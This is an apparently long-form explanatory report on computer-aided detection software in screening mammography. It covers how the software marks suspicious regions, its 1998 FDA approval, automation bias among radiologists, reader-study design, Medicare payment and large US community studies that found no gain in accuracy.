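# What computer-aided detection in mammography shows about experts' reliance on advisory AI

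## How mammograms are read and what the software adds

A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of the breasts. Screening programmes regularly offer one to women who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding breast cancer while it is still easy to treat. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses these images and marks spots that might be cancer. A radiologist then looks at the marks and decides what to do. Because the decision stays with the radiologist, mammography is a good place to study how a machine's advice affects an expert's judgment. American regulators approved the first commercial CAD system in 1998. In this report, CAD means the software that came before deep learning, and the newer programs that learn from large sets of mammograms are called deep-learning tools.

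### The screening task

The person who interprets a mammogram is called its reader. In the United States this is a radiologist, and in Britain it is sometimes a specially trained radiographer or a breast clinician. The reader examines four images per woman, two views of each breast, and looks mainly for microcalcifications and masses. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium, a few tenths of a millimetre across or smaller, that tend to lie in clusters. They are the main sign by which readers find cancers that have not yet left the milk ducts. Masses are larger and less distinct, often with strands radiating from them, and absorb X-rays about as much as the normal tissue around them. Almost all examinations are normal, and *Image analysis in medical imaging*, a review of the field, describes the work as repetitive and the signs as subtle.

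The reader's only decision about each woman is whether to recall her for further tests. If she is recalled, more imaging and sometimes a biopsy determine whether she has cancer. Failing to recall a woman with cancer is a false-negative error, which delays her treatment, and recalling a healthy woman is a false-positive error, which causes her anxiety and may lead to a needle biopsy. False negatives occur when the reader either doesn't notice the cancer or notices it but judges it harmless. Developers designed CAD to address the first problem.

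In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues counted both errors in ordinary American practice. Their data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a group of registries that link mammograms to cancer records, and included 129,807 digital examinations that radiologists read without computer-aided detection between 2003 and 2009. The rounded counts per 1,000 of these examinations are as follows.

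| Per 1,000 examinations | Cancer diagnosed in the follow-up year | No cancer diagnosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 4.3 | 85.8 | 90.1 |
| Not recalled | 0.6 | 909.2 | 909.9 |
| Total | 4.9 | 995.1 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, which was 558 of 639 (87.3%) in the full data. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall, which was 118,025 of 129,168 (91.4%). Because cancer is rare, even with specificity above 90%, readers recall about twenty women without cancer for more tests for every cancer they find.

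The 0.6 missed cancers are interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Lehman and colleagues followed each woman for 12 months or until her next mammogram, whichever came first. This is an imperfect count of what readers overlook. It includes some cancers that were not visible on the earlier images, and it leaves out cancers that were visible but overlooked, caused no symptoms, and were found at the next screen, where they counted as successes. This second group may be large. *History and status of CAD and quantitative image analysis* (Giger, Chan and Boone, 2008) cites a retrospective review in which 67% of the cancers were visible on the women's previous mammograms.

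Radiologists also differ considerably in sensitivity. BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*, which covers 2007 to 2013, gives a sensitivity of 80.7% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and 93.8% for one at the 90th. Neither radiologist could easily learn her own sensitivity from experience, because at the rates in the table, a radiologist misses one cancer per roughly 1,600 examinations and hears of it months later, if at all. For the same reason, a radiologist who starts using CAD has little chance of telling from her own cases whether it is helping.

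In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. European programmes mostly use double reading, in which two people read each examination and settle any disagreement by discussion or with a third reader. British guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, makes the second reader mandatory, while the European Commission's *Breast cancer screening* guidelines only suggest one. *Does double reading mammography make sense?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, quotes an editorial by Solveig Hofvind, who heads Norway's screening programme, and the radiologist Christoph Lee, who think American patients would probably benefit from more readers. In an American clinic, CAD assists a reader who otherwise works alone, whereas in a European programme a second reader can already catch oversights, so CAD has to replace that reader or add to what two readers find.

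### How the software arrives at a prompt

Manufacturers kept their exact algorithms secret, but Giger and colleagues, medical physicists who worked on such systems, describe the steps that most published designs shared. A clinic that still used film first had to scan it; digital mammography later made that unnecessary. The program traced the outline of the breast to exclude everything outside it, then filtered the image to make possible lesions stand out. One early technique, developed on chest X-rays, made two versions of an image, one with the lesion enhanced and one with it suppressed. Subtracting the second from the first removed much of the normal anatomy and made the lesion easier to see.

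Next, the program searched for candidates, meaning any spots with enough contrast against their surroundings, and measured each one. For calcifications, the measurements included the size, shape and contrast of the individual specks and of the cluster they formed. For masses, programs also used the direction in which the grey levels changed and any radiating strands. A classifier, which might be a set of rules, a statistical formula or a small neural network, then used these measurements to separate likely lesions from normal tissue. Developers fitted it to candidates they already knew to be lesions or normal tissue. From these examples it learned only how to combine the measurements, which people had chosen.

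The software showed the reader a mark, called a prompt, for each candidate suspicious enough to pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers but also produces more false prompts. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examined a system that showed its prompts on a reduced copy of the mammogram, using an asterisk for a mass, a solid triangle for calcifications and a four-pointed star for both together. The researchers set the threshold so that the software found about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, and at that setting it produced 1.5 false mass prompts and 1.0 false calcification prompts per woman.

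That gap between masses and calcifications was typical. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, reports sensitivities of 98 to 99% for malignant microcalcifications and 75 to 89% for other signs, though sometimes as low as 50%. Only 15 to 20% of the cancers that screening detects appear as microcalcifications, so CAD was most sensitive to the smaller group of cancers.

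An early evaluation of the R2 ImageChecker, the leading commercial system of the time, found an average of 2.06 prompts per case, and another put its sensitivity at around 90%. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), a group of reliability engineers and psychologists at City University in London, cite both figures in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They point out that sensitivity and specificity need different definitions for a machine that only places prompts. The software's sensitivity is the share of cancers that it marks in the right place. It can fail on a cancer by placing no prompt on the woman's images (an unmarked cancer) or by placing prompts only in the wrong places (an incorrectly marked cancer). Its specificity is the share of normal cases without a single prompt. This was only 17.9% in *Comparison of standard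 and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of missed cancers. More than four in five normal cases there had at least one prompt, which would be an unacceptable recall rate for a radiologist.

The defence of such numbers is that a prompt only directs the reader's eye to a place on the image and does not recall the patient. The reader still judges whether what is there is malignant, and researchers used a separate name, computer-aided diagnosis, for software meant to help with that. *Computer aided detection (CAD)* (Castellino, 2005) describes the technology as "designed to decrease observational oversights", and Giger and colleagues compare it to a spellchecker. On this view, the software need not be as good as a radiologist, provided that it finds some of the cancers she overlooks. A program that detected 90% of cancers would be worthless if she would have recalled the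 same 90% without it.

### Thousands of prompts for one cancer

Lehman and colleagues worked out what a radiologist would have to do for CAD to raise sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic claim in the debate. Without CAD, a radiologist finds 4 to 5 cancers in 1,000 women. A 20% increase would bring that to 5 to 6, or one more cancer. The software also places 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts on those women's mammograms. The radiologist would have to act on the one prompt that marks the otherwise missed cancer and dismiss nearly all the others.

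The radiologist also has to dismiss false prompts very reliably. If she wrongly accepted one in a hundred, and each fell on a different woman whom she would not otherwise have recalled, she would add 20 to 40 recalls to the 90 or so that she makes per 1,000 women without software. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, mentions a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of prompts. This habit is necessary but hard to combine with vigilance, because the valuable prompt looks like all the rest and turns up once in several thousand.

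The optimistic figure also fits poorly with the table above. By the usual count, readers without software missed 0.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, which is less than the one extra cancer that CAD was supposed to find. The gain would therefore have to include cancers that would have caused no symptoms for more than a year, which are not counted as misses. This is possible, given how many cancers turn out to be visible on earlier images. But sensitivity as Lehman and colleagues measured it could not rise by a fifth from 87%, because it would exceed 100%.

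### Deep learning, and three ways to use the advice

A deep-learning tool differs from CAD in how it comes to recognise a cancer. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasound for Pancreatic Disorders*, a review that also covers computer-aided diagnosis in general, people designed the intermediate steps in the older systems, whereas a deep-learning program learns the whole sequence from image to result. In mammography, the program learns which patterns matter from a great many examinations with known outcomes. Besides marking regions, it scores how suspicious a region or the whole examination appears to be. Some older systems gave a hint of this by drawing larger prompts for likelier cancers. A score for the whole examination goes much further because it bears directly on the reader's decision about whether to recall the woman.

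In second-reader use, the standard arrangement for CAD, the reader first interprets the images unaided, then looks at the software's prompts and goes back to anything she may have overlooked. The "second reader" is the software, so only one person is needed. A prompt may lead her to recall a woman she would otherwise have passed, but she should never decide against a recall because there was no prompt. The label on the 1998 device carried a warning to that effect. If every reader followed this rule, CAD could cause extra false recalls but could not cause a missed cancer.

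This procedure may be harder to follow than it sounds. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter, suggest that a reader who expects prompts may let a doubtful case pass at the first look, assuming the software will bring her back to it. If the case is a cancer and no prompt appears, the patient is not recalled, even though the reader has obeyed the letter of the procedure by never changing a decision because a prompt was missing.

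In concurrent use, the reader sees the prompts or scores while first interpreting the images. This saves a second pass but leaves no record of what she would have decided alone. In triage, the software scores each examination before anyone looks at the images, and the score is used to decide how many people read it or the order in which examinations are read. A programme with double reading might give low-scoring examinations to one reader and high-scoring ones to two.

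### Automation bias

Each of these arrangements leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Alberdi and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in simulated flight, which divided the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error occurs when a person misses something because the machine missed it, as when a reader fails to recall a woman whose cancer carries no prompt. A commission error occurs when a person accepts a machine's false output, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt. Skitka and colleagues later found both types among students doing a simulated monitoring task. Many of the students followed the automated aid even though the experimenters had told them that it was fallible and that the other instruments were completely reliable.

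Mammography has no completely reliable instrument for the reader to check against, so it is harder to say how much weight the software deserves. In the test sets of a British trial that Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed, CAD left between 23% and 41% of normal cases without a prompt, but only one or two of the cancers in each set. Suppose, using round numbers close to these, that CAD leaves 30% of normal cases and 6% of cancers without a prompt, and that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. About 300 of the 1,000 women would have no prompt, and 0.3 of them would have cancer, or 1 in 1,000. The other 700 or so would have 4.7 cancers among them, or not quite 7 in 1,000. A prompt therefore raises the risk only slightly above the starting figure of 5 in 1,000, while having no prompts cuts it to a fifth.

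A reader who relaxes when she sees no prompts is making a reasonable inference about the average case. The inference is weakest for cancers that are hard to see, if the software also tends to miss them, as the London researchers found in their data. For these cancers, the lack of a prompt is very weak evidence that the mammogram is normal, and she may dismiss a faint shadow that, without the software, would have led her to recall the patient.

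## The 1998 approval as a second reader and the spread of the software

R2 Technology sold the first CAD system in the United States. Its label stated that the system did not pose this risk if radiologists followed the instructions. The company, based in Los Altos, California, had started in 1993 to market work from the University of Chicago's radiology department. Its product, the ImageChecker M1000, scanned mammography films with a laser, analysed them and displayed the images with prompts on monitors attached to a film viewer. Its list price was $179,500, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

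### The approval

R2 applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for premarket approval of the ImageChecker on 16 December 1997. The agency approved it on 26 June 1998, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database (number P970058). Premarket approval is the FDA's most demanding route to market for medical devices. Diagnostic Imaging reported that R2 chose it partly because it hoped the agency would hold competitors to the same standard, which some might not be able to afford.

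The FDA's outside advisers on radiology endorsed the device unanimously. At their meeting, William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, said that the ImageChecker could mark 31 to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists would currently identify, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. In its public announcement, FDA (1998) cited R2's own clinical studies of more than 40,000 mammograms and said that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It estimated that radiologists had overlooked half of the 20 cancers they missed, and that the other half had looked benign.

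The announcement gives no source for the figure of 88, but simple arithmetic reproduces it. A study of the ImageChecker two years later reported that the software marked 77% of the cancers radiologists had overlooked. If radiologists find 80 cancers in 100 and overlook another 10, marking 77% of those 10 raises the total to 87.7. If the FDA reached its figure this way, the eight extra cancers were ones the software had marked on old films, and no radiologist had yet found them with its help.

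The approval covered only second-reader use. The radiologist had to read the films unaided first, and after looking at the prompts on the monitors, went back to the same places on the original films. The requirement to read unaided first remained after film was replaced. AccessGUDID's *ImageChecker CAD 10.0*, an entry in a federal device catalogue, still describes a later version of the software as bringing regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading.

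The reading order was also the basis for R2's claim about safety. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, from the London group that re-analysed the British trial, quote the device's label in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013). According to the label, "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" when radiologists use the ImageChecker as directed. The claim depends on the radiologist's first reading being the same as it would have been without the software. She can make sure she never cancels a recall because a prompt is missing, but she cannot compare her first reading with the one she would have given had she known no prompts would follow.

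### The cancers on earlier mammograms

The 77% comes from Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*. From 13 American facilities, they collected 1,083 screening mammograms that had led to a biopsy-proven cancer. R2 publicised the study when it appeared and said the cases came from a pool of nearly 300,000 screening mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000).

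For 427 of the cancers, the researchers also had the woman's most recent earlier mammogram. Knowing where the cancer later appeared, they could see it on 286 of these (67%). A shadow that seemed insignificant at the time can look obvious to someone who knows the outcome, so panels of radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms without that knowledge. They judged that 115 (27% of the 427) warranted recall. The ImageChecker had correctly marked 89 of those 115 (77%).

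Warren Burhenne and colleagues then estimated how many cancers radiologists miss. They counted the 427 cancers that screening eventually found as successes and the 115 earlier mammograms as misses, which gave a sensitivity of 427 out of 542, or 79%. This is lower than the 87% in the American registries because it counts as misses the cancers that radiologists overlooked and found at a later screen. Those 115 cancers therefore appear twice, once as a miss and once as a success. CAD's potential benefit was thus an earlier diagnosis of cancers that screening would find anyway. The team concluded that CAD could potentially have reduced the misses by 77%.

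To see whether the prompts would cause more false alarms, they also measured the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after their clinics installed the system. The rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after, so they reported no significant increase. The slight fall is odd, because if radiologists follow the instructions, the device can only add recalls. It may be due to chance or a change in the women who came for screening. It would also be expected if radiologists acted on very few prompts, or recalled fewer women at the first look because they knew the software would check after them. The before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

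The FDA let R2 put the inferred benefit on its label. One approved claim was that for every 100,000 cancers that screening detected, the ImageChecker could lead to early detection of another 30,500. In February 2002 the agency approved a more careful claim, that the system could allow earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers among women who had had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before (beudamed's *P970058 S012*, a copy of the FDA's entry). That percentage and its margin of error (19.4 to 27.4%) match 100 cancers out of 427, so R2 had probably run a newer version of the software on the same earlier mammograms. AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002) reports that in October the company announced another approved claim, that using the system had reduced missed cancers by at least 33.6%.

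### From a correct prompt to a recall

The software marked 89 missed cancers. Concluding that radiologists would have found 89 more cancers with its help requires assuming that they act on correct prompts and that the software doesn't change how they search. Povyakalo and colleagues point to this kind of hidden assumption in studies that estimate the value of CAD by comparing what it marks with what readers see alone.

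A simple calculation shows how much depends on them. Let *r* be the share of the 89 correct prompts that lead to a recall, and let *h* be the share of the other 427 cancers that radiologists would have found alone but miss with the software. The change in the number of cancers recalled is 89*r* − 427*h*. The table shows the results of applying some invented values of *r* and *h* to the study's 542 cases.

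| Correct prompts acted on (*r*) | Cancers newly missed (*h*) | Cancers recalled, of 542 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | No software | 427 | 78.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 516 | 95.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 472 | 87.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 450 | 83.1% |
| 25% | 5% | 428 | 78.9% |
| 25% | 10% | 407 | 75.0% |

Radiologists already find far more cancers than they miss, so a small loss of vigilance offsets the gain from a large number of useful prompts. If they act on a quarter of the correct prompts, missing one in twenty of the cancers they used to find is enough to cancel the benefit.

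*r* may be well below 100%. The panels judged that the 115 mammograms warranted recall, but they were reviewing cases chosen by the researchers, in which cancer was far more common than in a clinic. A radiologist at work has learned to dismiss nearly every prompt. The original radiologist may also have noticed the spot and decided it was harmless, in which case a prompt would give her no new information.

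FDA discussed this gap in its summary of the evidence for MammoReader, a rival system that it approved in January 2002. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, an entry in a software consultancy's database of FDA decisions, reproduces the summary in full. According to the summary, the system helps only if the radiologist agrees that the marked region is suspicious. To estimate how often radiologists would agree, the manufacturer had three radiologists review each of 327 cancers together with the woman's earlier mammogram, which a radiologist had read as negative. They knew where the cancer was, and said whether they would have recalled the woman if something had drawn their attention to the spot. Weighting each case by the share of the three who said yes gave 109 cancers (33%), of which the software had marked 75. FDA acknowledged that the resulting estimate, earlier detection of 23% of the cancers, might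 be too high because the radiologists weren't blinded.

In the same data, MammoReader marked 74% of the cancerous lesions that all three radiologists would have recalled, but only 46% of those that just one would have. It therefore gave the least help with the lesions on which radiologists disagreed, where the decision was hardest.

MammoReader's manufacturer also tested recall, with ten radiologists and 300 routine examinations. Each radiologist read half of the examinations with the software and half without. The recall rate was 18.1% with the software and 15.1% without it, an increase FDA considered acceptable. The radiologists did not learn whether a case would come with prompts until they had finished their own reading. This is good experimental practice because it stops them from reading the two groups of cases differently. But it also removes the main reason for a radiologist to relax,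 which is knowing that prompts are coming, as she always does in a clinic that has bought the software. The experiment could therefore measure how many recalls the prompts added, but it could not test the assumption that radiologists search the images the same way when they have the software.

FDA did not send MammoReader to its advisory panel because it judged that the evidence largely duplicated what the panel had already seen. FDA was now applying the reasoning behind the ImageChecker's approval to competing products.

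### Medicare payment and adoption

Some people doubted that the device was worth its price. Edward Sickles, who headed breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging in 1998 that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". American clinics were slow to buy it. Three years after the approval, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms, according to Lehman and colleagues.

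In 2002 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, although part of that rise came from digital mammography replacing film. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

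R2's sales followed a similar course. The company sold its 500th ImageChecker in July 2002, about four years after the approval, and AuntMinnie's *R2 gets FDA okay for ImageChecker DM* (2003) lists a report from September 2003 that sales had reached 1,000. The second 500 had taken about fourteen months. A payment for each examination let clinics recover the price of the machine, and busy clinics would recover it fastest.

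Payment was probably not the only cause. In 2001 the radiologists Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported that CAD found additional cancers in their own practice, and digital mammography later removed the need to scan films. But payment better explains why adoption rose sharply when it did. Most of the spread happened before anyone had compared large numbers of ordinary examinations with and without the software, so high use is not evidence that radiologists had found it accurate.

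When Lehman and colleagues published their comparison in 2015 and found no gain in accuracy, the physician Joshua Fenton argued for ending payment for CAD in a commentary in the same journal, titled *Is It Time to Stop Paying for Computer-Aided Mammography?* Medicare ended the separate payment in 2017 but folded CAD into the fee for the mammogram itself, which clinics receive whether or not they use the software. Clinics no longer earned extra for running CAD, but those that already owned it had no financial reason to switch it off.

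### What the FDA requires now

In 2020 the FDA moved mammography CAD, including the ImageChecker, to a lower risk class. Manufacturers of new systems can now file a premarket notification (510(k)) to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They must also submit test results showing that the device improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed, which a count of correct marks on old mammograms does not show by itself.

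FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), describes how manufacturers might meet the requirement. The usual method is a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software. The images contain far more disease than a clinic would see. FDA suggests a main measure based on the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the reader becomes more or less willing to call a case suspicious. A larger area under the curve means that the reader is better at separating cancers from normal cases. FDA also asks for the reader's sensitivity and specificity in actual recall decisions.

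One CAD system that went through such a test was the M-Vu. Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* reports that 21 radiologists read 280 cases, half of them cancers. Their average score rose from 0.812 to 0.839 on a scale that runs to 1 and gives credit for finding a lesion in the right place. This is better evidence than a count of marks because the radiologists had to decide what to do about each prompt, so it tests *r*, at least in a laboratory.

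A reader study's design determines whether it can detect a loss of vigilance. For second-reader software, FDA describes a sequential design, in which the reader records a decision without the software, then immediately sees the prompts and records another. Both decisions depend on the same initial search. If the reader searches less carefully because she expects prompts, her unaided score falls and the software seems to add more than it does. FDA recognises this problem and suggests withholding prompts from some randomly chosen cases and letting the reader find out only after her first decision, much like the remedy in the MammoReader study. This makes the comparison fairer, but again by preventing the less careful searching that might occur in a clinic.

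FDA describes a crossover design for concurrent use. The reader interprets every case twice, once with the software and once without, with at least four weeks between sessions so that she forgets the images. Any cancers that she misses because she relied on the software lower her aided score, but an average can hide the loss. Suppose that a test set has 140 cancers, of which the software marks 126. If its prompts raise sensitivity by 5 percentage points on the marked cancers, and their absence lowers it by 20 points on the other 14, readers find about 6 more of the marked cancers and about 3 fewer of the unmarked ones. The study would report an improvement of roughly 2.5 points, and nobody would see the loss unless the manufacturer separated the results for marked and unmarked cancers.

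FDA does not ask for that separation. It recommends breaking down the results by factors such as the type, size and location of the lesion, but its examples do not include whether the software's output was correct. It also advises against adding cases to the test set because of how the software performed on them. This prevents manufacturers from filling the set with cases their product handles well, but it also keeps the number of software errors small, so even a separate analysis would have little statistical power. FDA warns that readers may behave differently when they know their decisions will not affect a patient's care.

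Many deep-learning tools fall outside this guidance because they score lesions as well as mark them, or sort examinations for triage. FDA tells manufacturers of these tools to contact the agency about what evidence to provide. MammoScreen, one such tool, marks suspicious regions and scores each region, each breast and the whole examination from 1 to 10. Innolitics lists a retrospective reader study of 240 screening examinations as the evidence for MammoScreen. FDA cleared the fourth version in July 2025 as a concurrent reading aid, so the safeguard on which R2 based its claim in 1998, a complete reading before any prompt appears, no longer applies.

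## The American community studies that found no gain in accuracy

None of the tests behind the approvals counted the cancers that radiologists missed in ordinary screening when they used the software. In *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer* (2004), Elmore and Carney noted that it was difficult to generalize from the old, cancer-rich test cases used for FDA approval to actual screening. Both later worked with Joshua Fenton, of the University of California, Davis, who led two large studies of ordinary clinics. Lehman and colleagues published a third in 2015.

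All three studies drew on the BCSC registries. Clinics chose whether to buy CAD, and the researchers compared the results afterwards. They did not assign clinics or women to CAD.

### Seven clinics that installed the ImageChecker

Fenton's first study appeared in April 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington state, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The mammograms dated from 1998 to 2002, and 2,351 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven facilities installed CAD in that period. All seven used R2's ImageChecker, for an average of 18 months. Fenton's team could compare their results with CAD to their earlier results without it, and to results from the 36 facilities that never installed it.

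At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Recalls rose from 101 to 132 per 1,000 women, and biopsies rose by 19.7%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 31 extra recalls per 1,000 women are about what one would expect if radiologists wrongly accepted one false prompt in a hundred.

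Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could also easily have been chance. Only 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer, so the 95% confidence interval for the 84.0% ran from 77.3% to 89.4%. The team estimated that 157 women would be recalled, and 15 would have a biopsy, for each additional cancer found. This estimate seems to assume that the rise in sensitivity was real. The study had about 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so a rise of 3.6 percentage points would mean 0.2 more cancers found per 1,000, with 31 more recalls. But the number of cancers found rose by only 0.05 per 1,000, which would mean about 620 recalls for each additional cancer.

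A radiologist who simply becomes more willing to recall patients stays on the same receiver operating characteristic curve, so more recalls alone would not mean that radiologists had become less accurate. Fenton's team estimated the area under the curve at 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. This area is the chance that a radiologist will find a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so radiologists would get 87 of 100 such pairs right with CAD and 92 without it. The comparison used all the facilities, so it depends on how well the team adjusted for differences between them.

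The kinds of cancer found also changed after the seven facilities installed CAD, with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rising from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers that radiologists found. In DCIS, the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some DCIS develops into invasive cancer, which grows into the surrounding tissue, and some would never cause harm. DCIS often shows up as microcalcifications, the sign that CAD marks best. Per 1,000 mammograms, radiologists found more DCIS (1.57, up from 1.17) and fewer invasive cancers (2.63, down from 2.98), although neither change was statistically significant by itself.

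### The objections

Many radiologists rejected the findings. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, collected their objections and Fenton's replies. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist in Rochester, New York, noted that the radiologists using CAD had less experience and that the women they screened were at lower risk than those at the other facilities. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between the two groups of facilities. But the radiologists and patients at the seven facilities changed little when they installed CAD, so these differences don't explain why specificity fell there. Specificity at these facilities also went from higher than at the other 36 to lower, which a drift back towards the average would not have caused.

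Destounis also said that the radiologists were still learning to use the prompts. Fenton replied that a learning period of 18 months would itself matter. When his team left out the first three months at each facility, the fall in specificity was slightly larger. They also found no sign that the effects faded with time. But the study had an average of only 18 months of data, so it could not show how radiologists would perform after several years.

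The small number of facilities was a more serious problem. Andy Smith, of the company that by then owned R2, told Ridley that virtually none of the conclusions were statistically significant. The changes in specificity and biopsies were very unlikely to be due to chance, but he was right about sensitivity and the number of cancers found, which were the main reasons to buy the software. Fenton's team acknowledged the problem and estimated that a good test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. With only seven facilities, an unrelated change at one or two could also have affected the averages.

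ACR (2007), the American College of Radiology, added that newer software might perform better. It also pointed out that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD. The registries recorded the final decision for each woman but not the radiologist's judgment before seeing the prompts.

The two sides disagreed most clearly about the increase in DCIS. The radiologist Stephen Feig considered it a benefit, because he expected most DCIS found by mammography to become invasive. Fenton answered that many of these tumours might grow too slowly ever to be diagnosed, or might be found by ordinary mammography at an early invasive stage. The study could not settle this, because women with DCIS usually have treatment, so nobody sees what would have happened without it.

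One of Fenton's co-authors, Carl D'Orsi, was a paid adviser to R2 and owned part of it. He had also worked on the company's study of earlier mammograms. He did not dispute the results, and told Ridley that their main lesson was that radiologists must finish reading a mammogram before they turn on CAD. He also warned radiologists not to dismiss a worrying finding just because the software had not marked it. The label already said this, so his advice suggests that some radiologists were not following it. Another prominent radiologist told Diagnostic Imaging that nobody knew how widespread misuse was.

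### A larger study of film mammograms

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) answered some of these objections with more data in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. They studied over 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women in seven states between 1998 and 2006. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that 25 of the 90 facilities used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months. Radiologists used CAD when screening 1,013 women with cancer, more than six times as many as in the first study.

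At the facilities that installed CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. CAD therefore added about 5 recalls per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 31 in the first study. The critics had been at least partly right about false alarms, since data from the small group of early users had overstated the problem. But the larger study did not find the benefit that the critics expected more data to reveal. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without CAD.

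Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, thought that most studies of CAD measured the wrong thing. He argued that CAD cannot be expected to increase the number of cancers found, and that users can at most hope to find them at an earlier stage (AuntMinnie, 2011). To take an invented example, suppose that five new cancers become visible each year in a group of women who have annual mammograms. Without CAD, the radiologist finds four of them immediately and the fifth at the next screen. Each year she finds four new cancers and one left over from the year before, five in all.

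Now suppose that CAD enables her to find all five immediately. In the first year with CAD she finds six, including the one left over. After that she finds five a year, as before, but one woman in five gets her diagnosis a year earlier. Sensitivity as the registries measure it stays at 100%, because in this example no cancer causes symptoms between screens. Detection rates and sensitivity can therefore stay the same even if CAD provides the benefit that R2 had inferred from its earlier mammograms.

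Cancers found a year sooner should on average be smaller and less likely to have spread. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection* examined this, and according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a later review, invasive cancers found with CAD were no better in stage, size or lymph node status. This largely answers Nishikawa's argument as it applies to invasive cancers. It leaves open whether CAD finds some cancers as DCIS that would have become invasive before the next screen, since those cancers would not be counted in the invasive group.

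### Half a million digital mammograms read with CAD

Both of Fenton's studies relied on film, which American clinics were abandoning. Lehman and colleagues used only digital examinations. They studied 625,625 examinations from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of the examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it. Of the 271 radiologists, who worked at 66 facilities, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 sometimes did.

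The table gives the main results. Its rates are the statistical model's estimates for a typical radiologist, so they differ slightly from the raw counts, which give 4.3 cancers found per 1,000 examinations in both groups. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if CAD had no effect, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and time since the last mammogram.

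| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity for invasive cancer | 82.1% | 85.0% | 0.28 |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 0.58 |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% | 0.35 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

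The only clear difference is that radiologists found more DCIS with CAD, as they had in the first of Fenton's studies. The increase was about one case in 4,000 examinations. Sensitivity for DCIS was still about the same with CAD (93.2%) and without it (94.3%). DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so an overlooked case is seldom diagnosed within the year and seldom counts as a miss. This makes sensitivity for DCIS high almost by definition, and a poor measure of how much DCIS radiologists overlook.

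The interval cancers are harder for defenders of CAD to explain, because catching oversights should prevent some such cancers. They were no rarer with CAD and, if anything, slightly more common.

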